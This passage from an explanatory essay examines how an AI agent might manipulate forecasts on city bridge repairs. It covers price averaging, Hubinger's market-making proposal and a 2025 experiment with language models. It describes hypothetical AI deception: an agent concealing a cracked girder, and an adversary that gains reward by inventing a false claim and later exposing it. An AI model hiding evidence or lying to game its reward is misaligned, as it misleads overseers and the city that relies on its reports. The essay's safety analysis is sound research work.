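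Averaging the price over a month does nothing if nobody trades against the agent, because one purchase then raises the price for the whole month. The small markets on Manifold were closer to this case, with more than half of a manipulated price change remaining after 60 days. Averaging also delays credit for real improvements, since a repair completed halfway through the month raises the average by only half as much as it raises the price. Averaging seems to have worked for Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, but Bitcoin is one of the most heavily traded assets in the world, and few people would trade in a market on a city's bridges.

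All three rules leave the agent other ways to influence the forecast. An agent that can no longer trade profitably has more reason to put effort into its report. In a decision market, the city would also need to randomise its choice or find another way to protect against free bets on rejected plans.

### Rewarding one model for changing another's forecast

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed making forecast manipulation somebody's job. In *AI safety via market making*, a post from 2020, one model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes a message intended to change that prediction as much as possible. The predictor updates its forecast, the adversary tries again, and they continue until the forecast stops moving. If p₁, p₂, … are the successive forecasts, the adversary's reward for message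 t is

|p_(t+1) − p_t|

The predictor's reward depends on how close each forecast was to the person's final view. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

The bridge agent gains only when the forecast rises, but the adversary gains when it moves in either direction. If the bridge agent doesn't mention a cracked girder, an adversary that knows about the crack can earn a large reward by revealing it. Lies should stop earning reward during training, because if the adversary can expose any lie in a later message, the person's final view doesn't depend on the lie, and a well-trained predictor will ignore it from the start.

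This requires the adversary to optimize only the reward for its current message, the same short-sightedness that MONA imposes. Suppose the forecast is 93%, the truth about the crack would lower it to 75%, and a false claim about new steel would raise it to 97%. A short-sighted adversary reveals the crack immediately, because that earns 18 points and the false claim earns only 4. One that plans ahead could make the false claim first, then expose it along with the crack, and earn 4 + 22 = 26 points. Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help check that both models remain short-sighted, and letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself about the information they had when they made a claim. Nobody has shown that such checks work reliably.

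The person must also end up closer to the truth after hearing more arguments. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may stay more convincing than any reply. Readers of the post raised further problems:

- The adversary's first message might persuade the person to stop reading, so that no correction ever reaches them.
- The forecasts might never settle, if the adversary can always find something that changes the person's mind again.
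- Some questions take longer to think through than any in training. One reader asked what the method would have told an educated person in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea.

For the bridges, a more practical condition is that the city give the adversary the sensor readings rather than the agent's summary of them, because the adversary can't reveal a crack it doesn't know about. Even then, the city would get a prediction of an engineer's considered opinion, which could still be wrong about the river.

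Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models. For up to ten rounds, one copy of a model gave a probability and its reasons, and another argued for a change. On average, the final answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first ones, depending on the subject. The average change for OpenAI's models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and two of the five models did worse on four of the five sets of questions. Some of the gains may have come simply from giving the model more chances to reconsider.

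The experiment didn't test the incentives in Hubinger's proposal, because the researchers told the second copy to change the forecast instead of training it with a reward for doing so. They also assumed that both copies argued in good faith. A closer test would train the second copy on that reward and count how often it lied as training went on.
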